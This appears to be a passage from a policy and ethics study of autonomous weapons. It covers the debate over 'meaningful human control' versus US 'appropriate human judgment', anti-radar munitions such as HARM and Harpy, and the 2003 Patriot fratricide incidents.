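By 2022 these ideas had spread well beyond campaign groups. Puscas (2022) found in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that people in the field widely regarded the three kinds of control as practical limits on autonomous weapons. She also quoted the report of the GGE's 2020 session, which accepted that effective human control, involvement or judgment "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control".

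### Tracking and tracing

A list of measures does not explain why, together, they amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, attempted an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble outside may recognise that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour comes from his own mind but does not respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to the whole arrangement of people, software and hardware that produces an attack.

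Their first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrowed the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. To pass, the system would have to register children if they were at the target, register their absence if they were not, and hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so.

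A good record does not prove that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Weapons can have the same flaw. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), by the group Article 36, warns that a shell whose sensors respond to the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine might also strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The shell could score perfectly on a range where only tanks have warm engines, but that score would not show what it would do near civilian vehicles.

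Tracking is very close to the American idea of carrying out intent. The strike after the ceasefire could serve as an example of a tracking failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Neither meaningful human control nor fidelity to intent guarantees a lawful attack, so both camps also need the rules of distinction and proportionality.

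Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account differs from the American one, though, in how it treats luck. If the commander's drone flies for an hour, destroys two enemy tanks and happens to meet no civilians, it has done what the commander intended. Whether it tracked the commander's reasons depends on what it would have done if a bus had come down the road. The Pentagon's testing rules address the same worry by calling for trials in realistic conditions, but the definition of an unintended engagement applies only to what actually happened. The accounts also differ on whose reasons count. The American formula refers to commanders and operators, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, policymakers or legislators. On their account, a weapon could be under human control because it rejected an order that its designers had programmed it to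 reject. The drawback is that people who disagree about whose reasons matter will also disagree about whether a weapon is under control.

Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The words "effectuate intent" contain no equivalent condition. The term "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

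Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In one of the paper's examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

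The condition also bears on an argument among supporters of human control about whether somebody must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, held that somebody must. Roorda, another scholar, thought that commanders who followed NATO's targeting procedures before launch would keep enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can be in control from far away and in advance, but they doubted that a procedure could give commanders the understanding it requires. A general would have to weigh, among other things, how well the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. They judged in 2018 that a robot deciding to attack without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.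 The technology has changed a great deal since, but their two conditions do not depend on its state in 2018, and they expressly allowed that later weapons might satisfy them.

### Four objections from the United States

The United States set out its case against the phrase in August 2018, in eight paragraphs of the working paper on human-machine interaction. It first complained, correctly, that states interpret "human control" differently, which hinders discussion. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that the phrase was circulating without the reference to individual attacks. Some people could therefore take it to mean control over the weapon, and others control over its critical functions. The drone's operator might have considerable control over the weapon, being able to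 steer it and bring it home, without choosing any of its targets.

One reply is that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no clearer than "meaningful human control". Article 36 argued in 2016 that any adjective, including "appropriate", leaves the human role undefined until states spell it out. The United States called "appropriate" a flexible term in its own paper, so it is poorly placed to object to vagueness in itself. It could answer that a flexible term does less harm in one department's policy, where officials review each weapon, than in an international rule that governments with opposing interests would interpret for themselves. That is a fair point about drafting, but it is a reason to define the human role carefully before writing it into law, and in 2018 the United States also opposed setting any new international standards.

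The United States also objected that these systems vary so much that studying human control of one weapon may reveal little about another. This is true of joysticks, consoles and firing circuits, and a rule about them would soon be out of date. The three kinds of control in the SIPRI and ICRC study are more general. Boulanin and colleagues recommended them to governments partly because they "are not tied to specific technologies". The same questions apply to a naval gun and a loitering drone: how long it operates, what else matches its target profile and whether anyone can stop it. In 2017, Article 36 drew up a list of such questions for legal reviews.

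Boulanin and colleagues agree that no single combination of controls suits every situation. A common question is still useful, even though the answers will differ. The Pentagon's own Directive, for example, applies one set of requirements on time limits, interfaces and training to very different weapons.

A more legal objection is that human control is a means, not an end. The United States observed that the existing treaties, including the CCW and its protocols, do not try to increase human control "as such". They aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is useful to the extent that it serves those aims. On this view, it would be a mistake to require control even where it protected nobody.

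Article 36 had answered this argument before the United States made it. The 1977 treaty's rules on precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the target, choose the means of attack and call the attack off in certain circumstances. They cannot do so without some way of acting on their conclusions, so the law presupposes control as a means. The United States is not a party to that treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. At least one older rule also makes control a condition of lawful use. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This rule covers only one kind of weapon, so the United States is right that no general standard exists, but the drafters evidently considered regulating control a reasonable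 way to protect ships.

Article 36 also wanted an explicit rule because the law requires human judgment about each "attack", and the group feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of that word. An hour of operation over a valley might count as one attack, then a week over a province, with a single legal assessment at the start of each. The group accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, which is a more permissive reading than the ICRC's. It insists only that an attack be limited enough in space and time for a person to judge the risk to civilians. The American objection does not address this concern, because the principles of distinction and proportionality do not by themselves determine how large an attack may be.

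In its last objection, the United States argued that "smart" weapons have increased human control and denied that autonomy reduces it. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that a person has identified. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell, searches for a category of target and guides itself to one. In the American view, people use these weapons to achieve specific military effects, can do so better with sensors than without them, and delegate no decision to the shell when it "selects" a vehicle.

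This argument is convincing when such weapons are compared with ordinary artillery. A gunner who fires unguided shells at a tank column cannot control where in the area each one lands, and any house there may be hit. A shell that steers towards a hot engine narrows the range of possible results, so the gunner has more control over them despite no longer choosing the point of aim.

But Article 36 had used the same shell as an example nearly five years earlier, and drew attention to the conditions under which it works. In its account, a commander chooses the location of the search area shortly before launch and knows its size, and the shell operates independently only until it detonates or neutralises itself. Because the area is small and the time short, Article 36 expected the commander to have enough information to judge what else the shell might hit. Much of the control in the American example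 therefore comes from narrow limits on the shell's autonomy. If engineers put the same sensor on a drone that could search a district for a day, it would hit engines just as accurately, but the commander would know far less about whose engines they were. The American examples show that autonomy can increase control, but not that more autonomy always does.

Some critics reject the premise that the weapon is a tool. Puscas cites Schwarz, who finds talk of control misleading because it assumes that users keep full agency over the technology, even as systems increasingly take on decision-making roles. This objection applies equally to Article 36 and the United States, since both treat the weapon as a machine.

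### The reflexive operator and the aircraft that pulls up

The United States gave two examples to show that control and judgment do not always occur together. In one, an operator has "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" but exercises little or no judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike.

The other is the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying into the ground causes 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16 fighter. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots. One pilot it saved was a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under the force of a manoeuvre. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reported that the trainee later met the squadron that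 had tested the system. He had no control over the aircraft when it pulled up, but it did what he would have wanted.

These cases differ in whether a person was operating the controls and in whether the result matched what the people responsible intended. The table also includes two cases from earlier sections. In its version of the reflexive operator's case, the software has made a mistake.

| | Result matches the intention | Result defeats the intention |
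|---|---|---|
| **A person operates the controls** | A soldier recognises an enemy fighter, aims and fires | An operator approves by reflex a strike on a school bus that software has labelled a tank |
| **Nobody operates the controls** | The aircraft pulls up while its pilot is unconscious | A drone with a jammed radio link destroys a tank 20 minutes after a ceasefire |

The reflexive operator and the unconscious pilot in the table show that control and fidelity to intent do not always go together. The United States is therefore right that manual control is neither necessary nor sufficient for force to do what people mean it to do. If the software happens to be right, the reflexive operator's strike will match the commander's intention, but the operator will have contributed nothing to the match.

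However, the table measures manual control. In 2013, Article 36 had used almost the same operator, who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, as an example of a person without meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a version of the case for the same purpose a few months before the American paper appeared. The United States described such an operator as having meaningful control without judgment, but its opponents did not consider this meaningful control. The example is a stronger objection to those who, like Asaro, want a human decision shortly before every attack, because a person can make that decision without thinking.

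On this account, in which control means more than holding the stick, a system under meaningful human control was protecting the unconscious pilot. The system passes the tracking test rather well. Air Combat Command describes a rule that it should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground, so it is supposed to not intervene when the pilot has a reason to fly low. If it activates wrongly, a conscious pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Tracing is also possible, because engineers tested a narrow function and understand what it does.

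If the table used meaningful control instead of manual control, the two awkward cases would move. The reflexive operator would join the jammed drone, where people lack control and the result is wrong, and the pilot would join the soldier. This removes the American counterexamples, but it does not prove that the two standards are the same. A well-understood weapon can still malfunction, so people can have meaningful control and get a result that nobody intended.

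The harder case is the reverse, in which a drone's learned software picks out tanks more accurately than any crew in thousands of trials, but nobody can explain how. Judged by results, the drone carries out its commander's intent very well, though Article 36's demand for transparent technology counts against it. Boulanin and colleagues would ask for less, since they think users need to understand a system only well enough to predict what it will do. Even so, the trials support a prediction only if the valley resembles the places where engineers ran them, and the wolf classifier shows how hard that can be to judge without seeing inside the software.

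### What clearer wording does not settle

Both sides reject operators who press a button without thinking, accept some automated defences and want users to understand their weapons. Much of the dispute over "judgment" and "control" is therefore about words, but governments have continued it for years, which suggests that something else is also at stake. At the 2025 talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful".

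The dispute is partly about whether to set a minimum level of human control that every state must meet. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reported that in March 2026 American representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. The American argument about changing technology has some weight, but the United States cannot claim flexibility for its own commanders and deny it to those of other states. A standard that each government applies to itself also lets Russia and China decide what is appropriate for their own weapons.

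Another question is how well personnel must understand a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive already calls for technology that personnel can understand and audit. Campaigners want comparable requirements in international law, where a new defense secretary could not remove them. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected when the chair's draft dropped a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", qualities it considered essential to meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, likewise called users' functional understanding a key component of such control.

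The deepest disagreement is about whether human judgment matters only for its results, as the American argument about protecting civilians suggests. Article 36 took a different view in 2013, arguing that nobody can calculate exactly when harm to civilians becomes excessive, and that the law depends on people who make that moral judgment and choose to obey. If trials showed that drones killed fewer civilians without a supervisor than with one, the American reasoning would provide a strong argument for removing the supervisor. Article 36 would still ask which person had judged that the remaining civilian deaths were not excessive.

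## Anti-radar missiles: which target did the operator intend?

An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves, and a missile with a suitable receiver can follow those waves back to the antenna. The American HARM missile and Israel's Harpy drone both attack radars this way. The ICRC counts military radars among the less troublesome targets for autonomous weapons, so HARM and Harpy are a favourable test of the idea that a weapon carries out its operator's intent. A HARM crew usually knows which radar it is attacking, but the people who launch a Harpy may not know whether the area contains a radar at all.

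### A known radar or any radar

HARM, short for high-speed anti-radiation missile, entered service in 1984. It is usually less independent than the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2020) suggests in stating that it can detect, attack and destroy a target "with minimum aircrew input". The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes a "pre-briefed" mode, in which the crew launches the missile on a high arc towards a known threat up to 150 kilometres away. When the missile comes close enough to detect the radar's signal, it locks on and homes in. If the enemy has switched the radar off before then, the missile destroys itself so that it does not fall on friendly troops.

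Harpy comes from Israel, whose government stresses human judgement across a weapon's whole life. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in *HARPY* (2025). Crews launch it from canisters on land or at sea, and IAI advertises that they can do so "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

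The journalist Kelsey Atherton compared HARM and Harpy in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. HARM flies for about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles between launch and detonation. Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, so it has over 30 times as long to encounter something its operators did not expect.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains how the seeker's limits tie a homing missile to its crew's choice of target. The seeker searches a small area for a short time, and crews launch the missile so that only their chosen target will be in view. The paper's earliest example is the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres before it began listening for a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship, aimed the torpedo at it and let the seeker correct the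 aim, rather than releasing it into the open ocean to hunt for ships.

A loitering munition searches for a target after it is launched. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz knew of only one such weapon in operation that chose its own targets, the Harpy. The United States had developed its own loitering anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but never deployed it.

Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a British parliamentary committee described the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons as attacking "prespecified target categories", but the Directive it summarised refers to individual targets or specific target groups. "Enemy radars" is a category, so Harpy would be semi-autonomous under Watts's paraphrase but is autonomous under the Directive's wording. The same distinction has come up in the Geneva talks, where the chair offered a reading of the phrase "specific group of targets" in 2026.

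### What a target profile can and cannot contain

Both weapons depend on a target profile. Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained such profiles in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of papers from a 2020 meeting in Brazil. A designer starts with a human idea, such as "fighting vehicle", and translates it into things a sensor can measure, such as size, shape and heat.

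A target profile never captures the user's intention exactly. Minor and Moyes use "target objects" for the things the user wants to hit and "remainder objects" for everything else that fits the profile. Their simplest example is an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under any weight above 150 kilograms. Its designer intended it for military vehicles, but many other vehicles weigh more than that. The more remainder objects there are, the further a weapon's behaviour may depart from its user's intention, even when it works properly.

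In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States had suggested a way to keep the remainder small. Sensors could look for "signatures", meaning characteristics specific to a military objective, such as radio frequencies that are generally absent from nature and from civilian objects. The United States added that many states already used weapons that detect enemy radar signals. Such a signature is much better evidence of a military target than engine heat, which tanks and school buses both give off.

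A signal may reveal the type of radar but not who owns it, because two armies may have bought the same model. It also contains no information about the building next to the radar. The radar-seeking missile in a later American example compares each signal with an onboard "library" of known emissions. According to FAS's *AGM-88*, technicians can reprogram the memory of the B version of HARM. People who never see the battlefield compile and update such libraries, and so help to decide, before a pilot takes off, what a missile may strike.

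Engineers can also add another sensor. Northrop Grumman's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* (2023) describes an upgrade of HARM that carries its own radar as well as a receiver for the enemy's signals. The radar provides evidence about an object that does not depend on what the object transmits.

The 2018 paper also suggested a geographic limit. If programmers confined a weapon to an area that was itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, its use would resemble artillery fire on that area. Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer, repeated both suggestions at the Rio seminar as ways to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful.

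The commander has already judged the whole headquarters complex to be a lawful target, so a weapon confined within its boundary hardly needs to tell one object from another. But a Harpy searches an area that is mostly not a lawful target, so whether it strikes a lawful one depends almost entirely on the signature in its target profile.

### Three uses of autonomy

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) sorts autonomy by what a commander uses it for: hitting a target the operator has chosen, informing the operator's choice, or engaging targets the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. In September 2020, the United States turned these three uses into draft conclusions for the GGE. It argued in *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020) that agreement on what existing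 law requires could help settle whether new law was necessary.

An operator identifies an enemy anti-aircraft missile system and fires an anti-radar missile at it. The missile detects the system's emissions, compares them with its library and steers to the target. Before launch, the operator has to decide that the system is a military objective and that the attack is not expected to cause excessive civilian harm. According to the United States, the legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" missile without sensors, because the operator is using the weapon in the same way, to hit a target they have already chosen.

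The sensors would make the missile illegal only if they made it so erratic that it became inherently indiscriminate. If tests show that they improve its accuracy, the operator may rely on them. The United States also suggested that choosing such a missile could count as a feasible precaution to protect civilians. Describing a weapon as a tool works best for this kind of missile, and HARM in its pre-briefed mode is a close example. The operator intends to hit one particular radar, so anyone can later ask whether the missile hit it.

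When a machine informs a decision, it provides an assessment and a person decides whether to attack. The American example is counter-battery radar, which tracks incoming shells back to the guns that fired them. Legally, commanders must assess the available information in good faith and give due regard to reducing the risk to civilians. Whether they may rely on the machine depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight they give it relative to other evidence, and how urgent the decision is.

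The United States thought it would seem reasonable for an operator to accept a system's assessment and strike when the system rarely gives false alarms, intelligence reports point to the same threat, and the unit is in combat. The attack would still have to meet the law's other requirements. If the system often errs, the surroundings contradict it, and there is no hurry, the operator should look for more information. An operator who approves every recommendation by reflex gives the machine too much weight and so fails this test. In 2018, the United States had described such an operator as having control without judgment.

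A single flight can combine this use with the previous one. In HARM's self-protect mode, the aircraft's warning receiver detects an enemy radar, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. A crew that fires in response relies on the receiver to find the target and the missile to hit it, with perhaps a few seconds for human judgement in between.

**Engaging targets unknown at activation.** A commander who fears rocket attacks may switch on an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles fired at a vehicle. Nobody on board knows when a rocket will come or from where. The United States also cited a commander who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass in case enemy tanks use it. Its papers do not mention Harpy, but a Harpy launched without a located target fits this category, as does the drone that hunts for any tank in the valley.

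In the 2020 draft conclusions, the United States wrote that the operator in this case "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets". It referred to carrying out an operator's intent to strike only when the operator had chosen the target. It also wrote that weapons should carry out their users' intent to comply with the law. A Harpy crew can have that intention, but it is too general to show whether the weapon hit the right radar.

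The law, on the American account, therefore asks the commander for something else. There are two ways to satisfy distinction. The commander can confine the weapon to an area that is a military objective, or can intend to attack whatever military objectives turn up, as long as the weapon is reliable enough to direct force at them. To satisfy proportionality, the commander has to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon. The 2020 document lists the relevant information:

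- which civilians and civilian objects will be in the area while the weapon operates;
- how well the weapon selects and engages military objectives;
- what harm it may do to civilians when it strikes one;
- how many military objectives it is likely to find;
- how well any precautions work.

In the United States' view, the military advantage weighed against civilian harm may include diverting the enemy's resources and attention or influencing where enemy forces move, as well as destroying targets. An enemy who knows that Harpys are overhead may leave the radars switched off, which helps the attacker's aircraft even if no Harpy strikes. The more such benefits a commander counts, the more civilian harm the commander can justify. The ICRC would exclude speculative benefits, since the law refers to a "concrete and direct" advantage.

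The commander must also take feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring and mechanisms that destroy or disable the weapon. A navy can warn shipping about a minefield, but a warning about a Harpy would prompt the enemy to switch off its radars. IAI sells Harpy as a fire-and-forget weapon, so operators who use it that way do not monitor each dive. They rely mainly on what they can set before launch, including the search area and the length of the flight.

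Active protection systems are a much easier case than Harpy, because the object that triggers one is flying towards the vehicle and is close to the people the system protects. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), these systems identify threats by their speed and trajectory. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away, so there is no time to consult anyone. Shooting down a projectile that is clearly hostile can still hurt people nearby. SIPRI reported that the United States, a pioneer of the technology, had not fielded such a system by 2017, partly because of the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

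The United States warned in 2019 that using a weapon to find unknown targets, when it was developed and tested to hit chosen ones, might create problems that its engineers had not anticipated. A crew that fired HARM into a region where it had located no radar would be taking that risk. The missile's seeker would be the same, but without knowing where a radar was, the crew could not predict which one the missile would hit.

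### Is a class of objects an intended target?

The ICRC's central objection applies to this last use. People who activate an autonomous weapon "do not choose, and likely will not know" which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen, because the weapon responds to a generalized profile. The ICRC therefore holds that users must know what else could set the weapon off in the circumstances of use. A commander who activates a weapon without knowing this is attacking indiscriminately, which the ICRC compares to "blind firing".

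The ICRC does not consider every attack on a class of objects unlawful. Among objects, it worries most about those that are military only because of how someone uses them. A lorry carrying soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon, and a target profile based on its shape would match it on both trips. A military radar's contribution to the enemy's war effort changes much less. The ICRC's proposed treaty would therefore allow autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, to target military radars if they met its other limits.

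Defenders of the American position can build on that concession. A commander who orders the destruction of any enemy radar in a given district tonight has an intention that covers some objects and excludes others, and a strike can fulfil or defeat it. Soldiers have long acted on such intentions. Artillery crews, for example, fire on a crossroads to stop the enemy from using it, without knowing who will be there when the shells land. The law forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective", but on this view a well-defined class of objects within a set area is specific enough.

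The comparison with artillery shows that the law has never required an attacker to identify each object by sight. It holds for a weapon confined to a headquarters complex, because the commander has judged the ground itself to be a target. It also supports the American argument about precision. In 2019 the United States argued that a weapon able to target enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than artillery fire or a marked and monitored minefield, in which case the law might even favour using it. If the alternative to a Harpy is to shell every hill where a radar might stand, the Harpy will probably hurt fewer people.

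The comparison fails because the Harpy's crew does not decide exactly where the explosion happens. Gunners choose the crossroads, and they can study it, count the houses and decide that the harm would be acceptable. Most of their shells will land near it. A Harpy explodes wherever somebody has switched on a matching radar, so the enemy chooses the place within the search area. An enemy commander may put a mobile radar on open ground or beside a hospital, and may move it after the Harpy has taken off. The Harpy's crew has chosen a class of radars but has not examined the surroundings of any of them.

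The age of the information also weakens the comparison with artillery. Gunners' information is usually a few minutes old when their shells land, whereas a Harpy crew's may be more than two hours old. Atherton likened loitering munitions to airborne mines, since both are explosives that react to whatever their sensors are built to detect. However, a mine can outlast the war it was laid for, while a Harpy runs out of fuel. The United States also compares them to mines, which is less comfortable than the comparison with artillery because the harm mines did to civilians led states to restrict them.

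The underlying question of when an attack begins is unsettled. The ICRC dates it from activation, but the United States wrote in 2019 that activating a weapon might not in itself be an attack. The two positions are closer in practice, because under the American proportionality test the commander also assesses the risk from activating the weapon. Both sides therefore want someone to think about the whole search area before launch. But the ICRC insists that every possible strike must be lawful, while under the American test the commander weighs an overall risk against an overall advantage. A commander could pass the American test despite one unlikely but very bad possibility, such as a radar beside a hospital, that the ICRC would expect the commander to rule out.

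### How limits change the odds: an invented example

An example with invented probabilities, which describe no real weapon, shows what limits on area and time can do. Suppose a munition searches a district for 2.5 hours. The district contains four emitters that are not targets, say a weather radar, an airport radar and the navigation radars of two fishing boats. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of matching the target profile at some point during the flight.

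The chance that any one of them does not match is 0.95, so the chance that none of the four matches is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If the commander redraws the boundary to leave out the harbour, only two such emitters remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^2 = 9.75 per cent, although the weapon itself has not changed.

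A shorter flight has a similar effect. Suppose the risk builds up evenly over time. With n emitters and a fraction f of the full flight, the chance of a false match is then 1 − 0.95^(n × f):

| Emitters that are not targets | Full flight | Half the flight | A quarter of the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 18.5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Two | 9.75% | 5% | 2.5% |

With the same profile and receiver but a search of only 4.5 minutes, the flight time that Atherton gives for HARM, the chance with all four emitters present would be about 0.6 per cent. On these assumptions, the short flight is the main reason a homing missile stays close to what its crew intended.

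An area limit can bring effects closer to intent than a time limit does if the commander knows something about where the targets and the civilians are. Suppose the district also contains one enemy radar, which the munition has an 80 per cent chance of detecting during a full flight. Halving the flight lowers that chance to about 55 per cent, so the commander gives up much of the benefit along with the risk. Excluding the harbour does not lower the chance if the enemy radar is inland. A time limit requires less knowledge, and it also guards against changes not included in this calculation, such as a third boat sailing into the area or a ceasefire.

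The sum also leaves out the possibility that the munition finds the enemy radar first and so never hits a fishing boat, which lowers the true risk of a wrong strike. The risks to the two boats may also not be independent. If both carry the same model of navigation radar, a flaw in the profile that affects one will affect the other, on every flight until somebody corrects the library.

Even without such a flaw, false matches add up over many flights. One is unlikely on any single flight over all four emitters, but a force that makes a hundred of these flights should expect at least one false match on about 18 or 19 of them. Minor and Moyes raised this problem with weapons that target people. If users know that a weapon misidentifies one target in ten, they know it will kill the wrong person about one time in ten, and Minor and Moyes consider that morally different from ordinary collateral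 harm. In American terms, each wrong strike would still be an unintended engagement, since nobody meant to hit a fishing boat. But the United States excuses "accidents or equipment malfunctions", and errors that occur at a rate testers measured before launch are hard to describe as either. The American list of relevant information implies that the commander would have to count the expected harm when assessing proportionality.

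Better engineering could reduce the 5 per cent, perhaps almost to zero, but the munition would still have no information about what stands beside a real enemy radar. To find that out, someone must know the area before launch or look at the target before the dive. IAI also makes a smaller Mini Harpy, which carries a camera as well as a radar receiver and can operate autonomously or with a person in the loop. In the second mode, an operator who saw a hospital next to the radar could call off the strike, unless the enemy had jammed the link.

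## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003: who answers for an attack nobody intended

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery shot down a British fighter-bomber that their computer had classified as an anti-radar missile, a weapon that could have targeted their own radar. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy jet that operators had taken for a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents. Nobody had wanted to hit a friendly aircraft, so both shoot-downs were unintended engagements in the sense that the Pentagon later adopted.

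Patriot is a land-based system of radars, control stations and launchers that the US Army first fielded in 1984. In semi-automatic mode the computer picks out threats, but an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this level of automation suited Safeguard but not Patriot. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another.

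### One minute over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radar missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed both men aboard, whom the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

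The board listed eight contributory factors, beginning with the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The misidentification happened in missile defence, the main American example of a task that suits machines.

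The IFF query failed partly because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit did not necessarily display such faults, and the crew could use the RAF's procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs was broken. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

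The battery was also short of information about the airspace around it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working alone, not that a machine was choosing targets. The board thought that with more information, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

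The crew might also have avoided the mistake by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had completed its training, which focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radar missile would have reached them in that minute.

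According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

### Two accounts of the Navy jet

After the Tornado incident, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each launch.

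On 2 April two Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's account of what happened next. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

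In Hawley's differing account, there was no ballistic missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and detected the F/A-18. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

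If Central Command was right, people meant to fire but misidentified the target. If Hawley is right, the officer did not mean to fire yet, and had either forgotten or never known what the order would do in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado incident set off the launch. In both accounts, several people could have prevented it.

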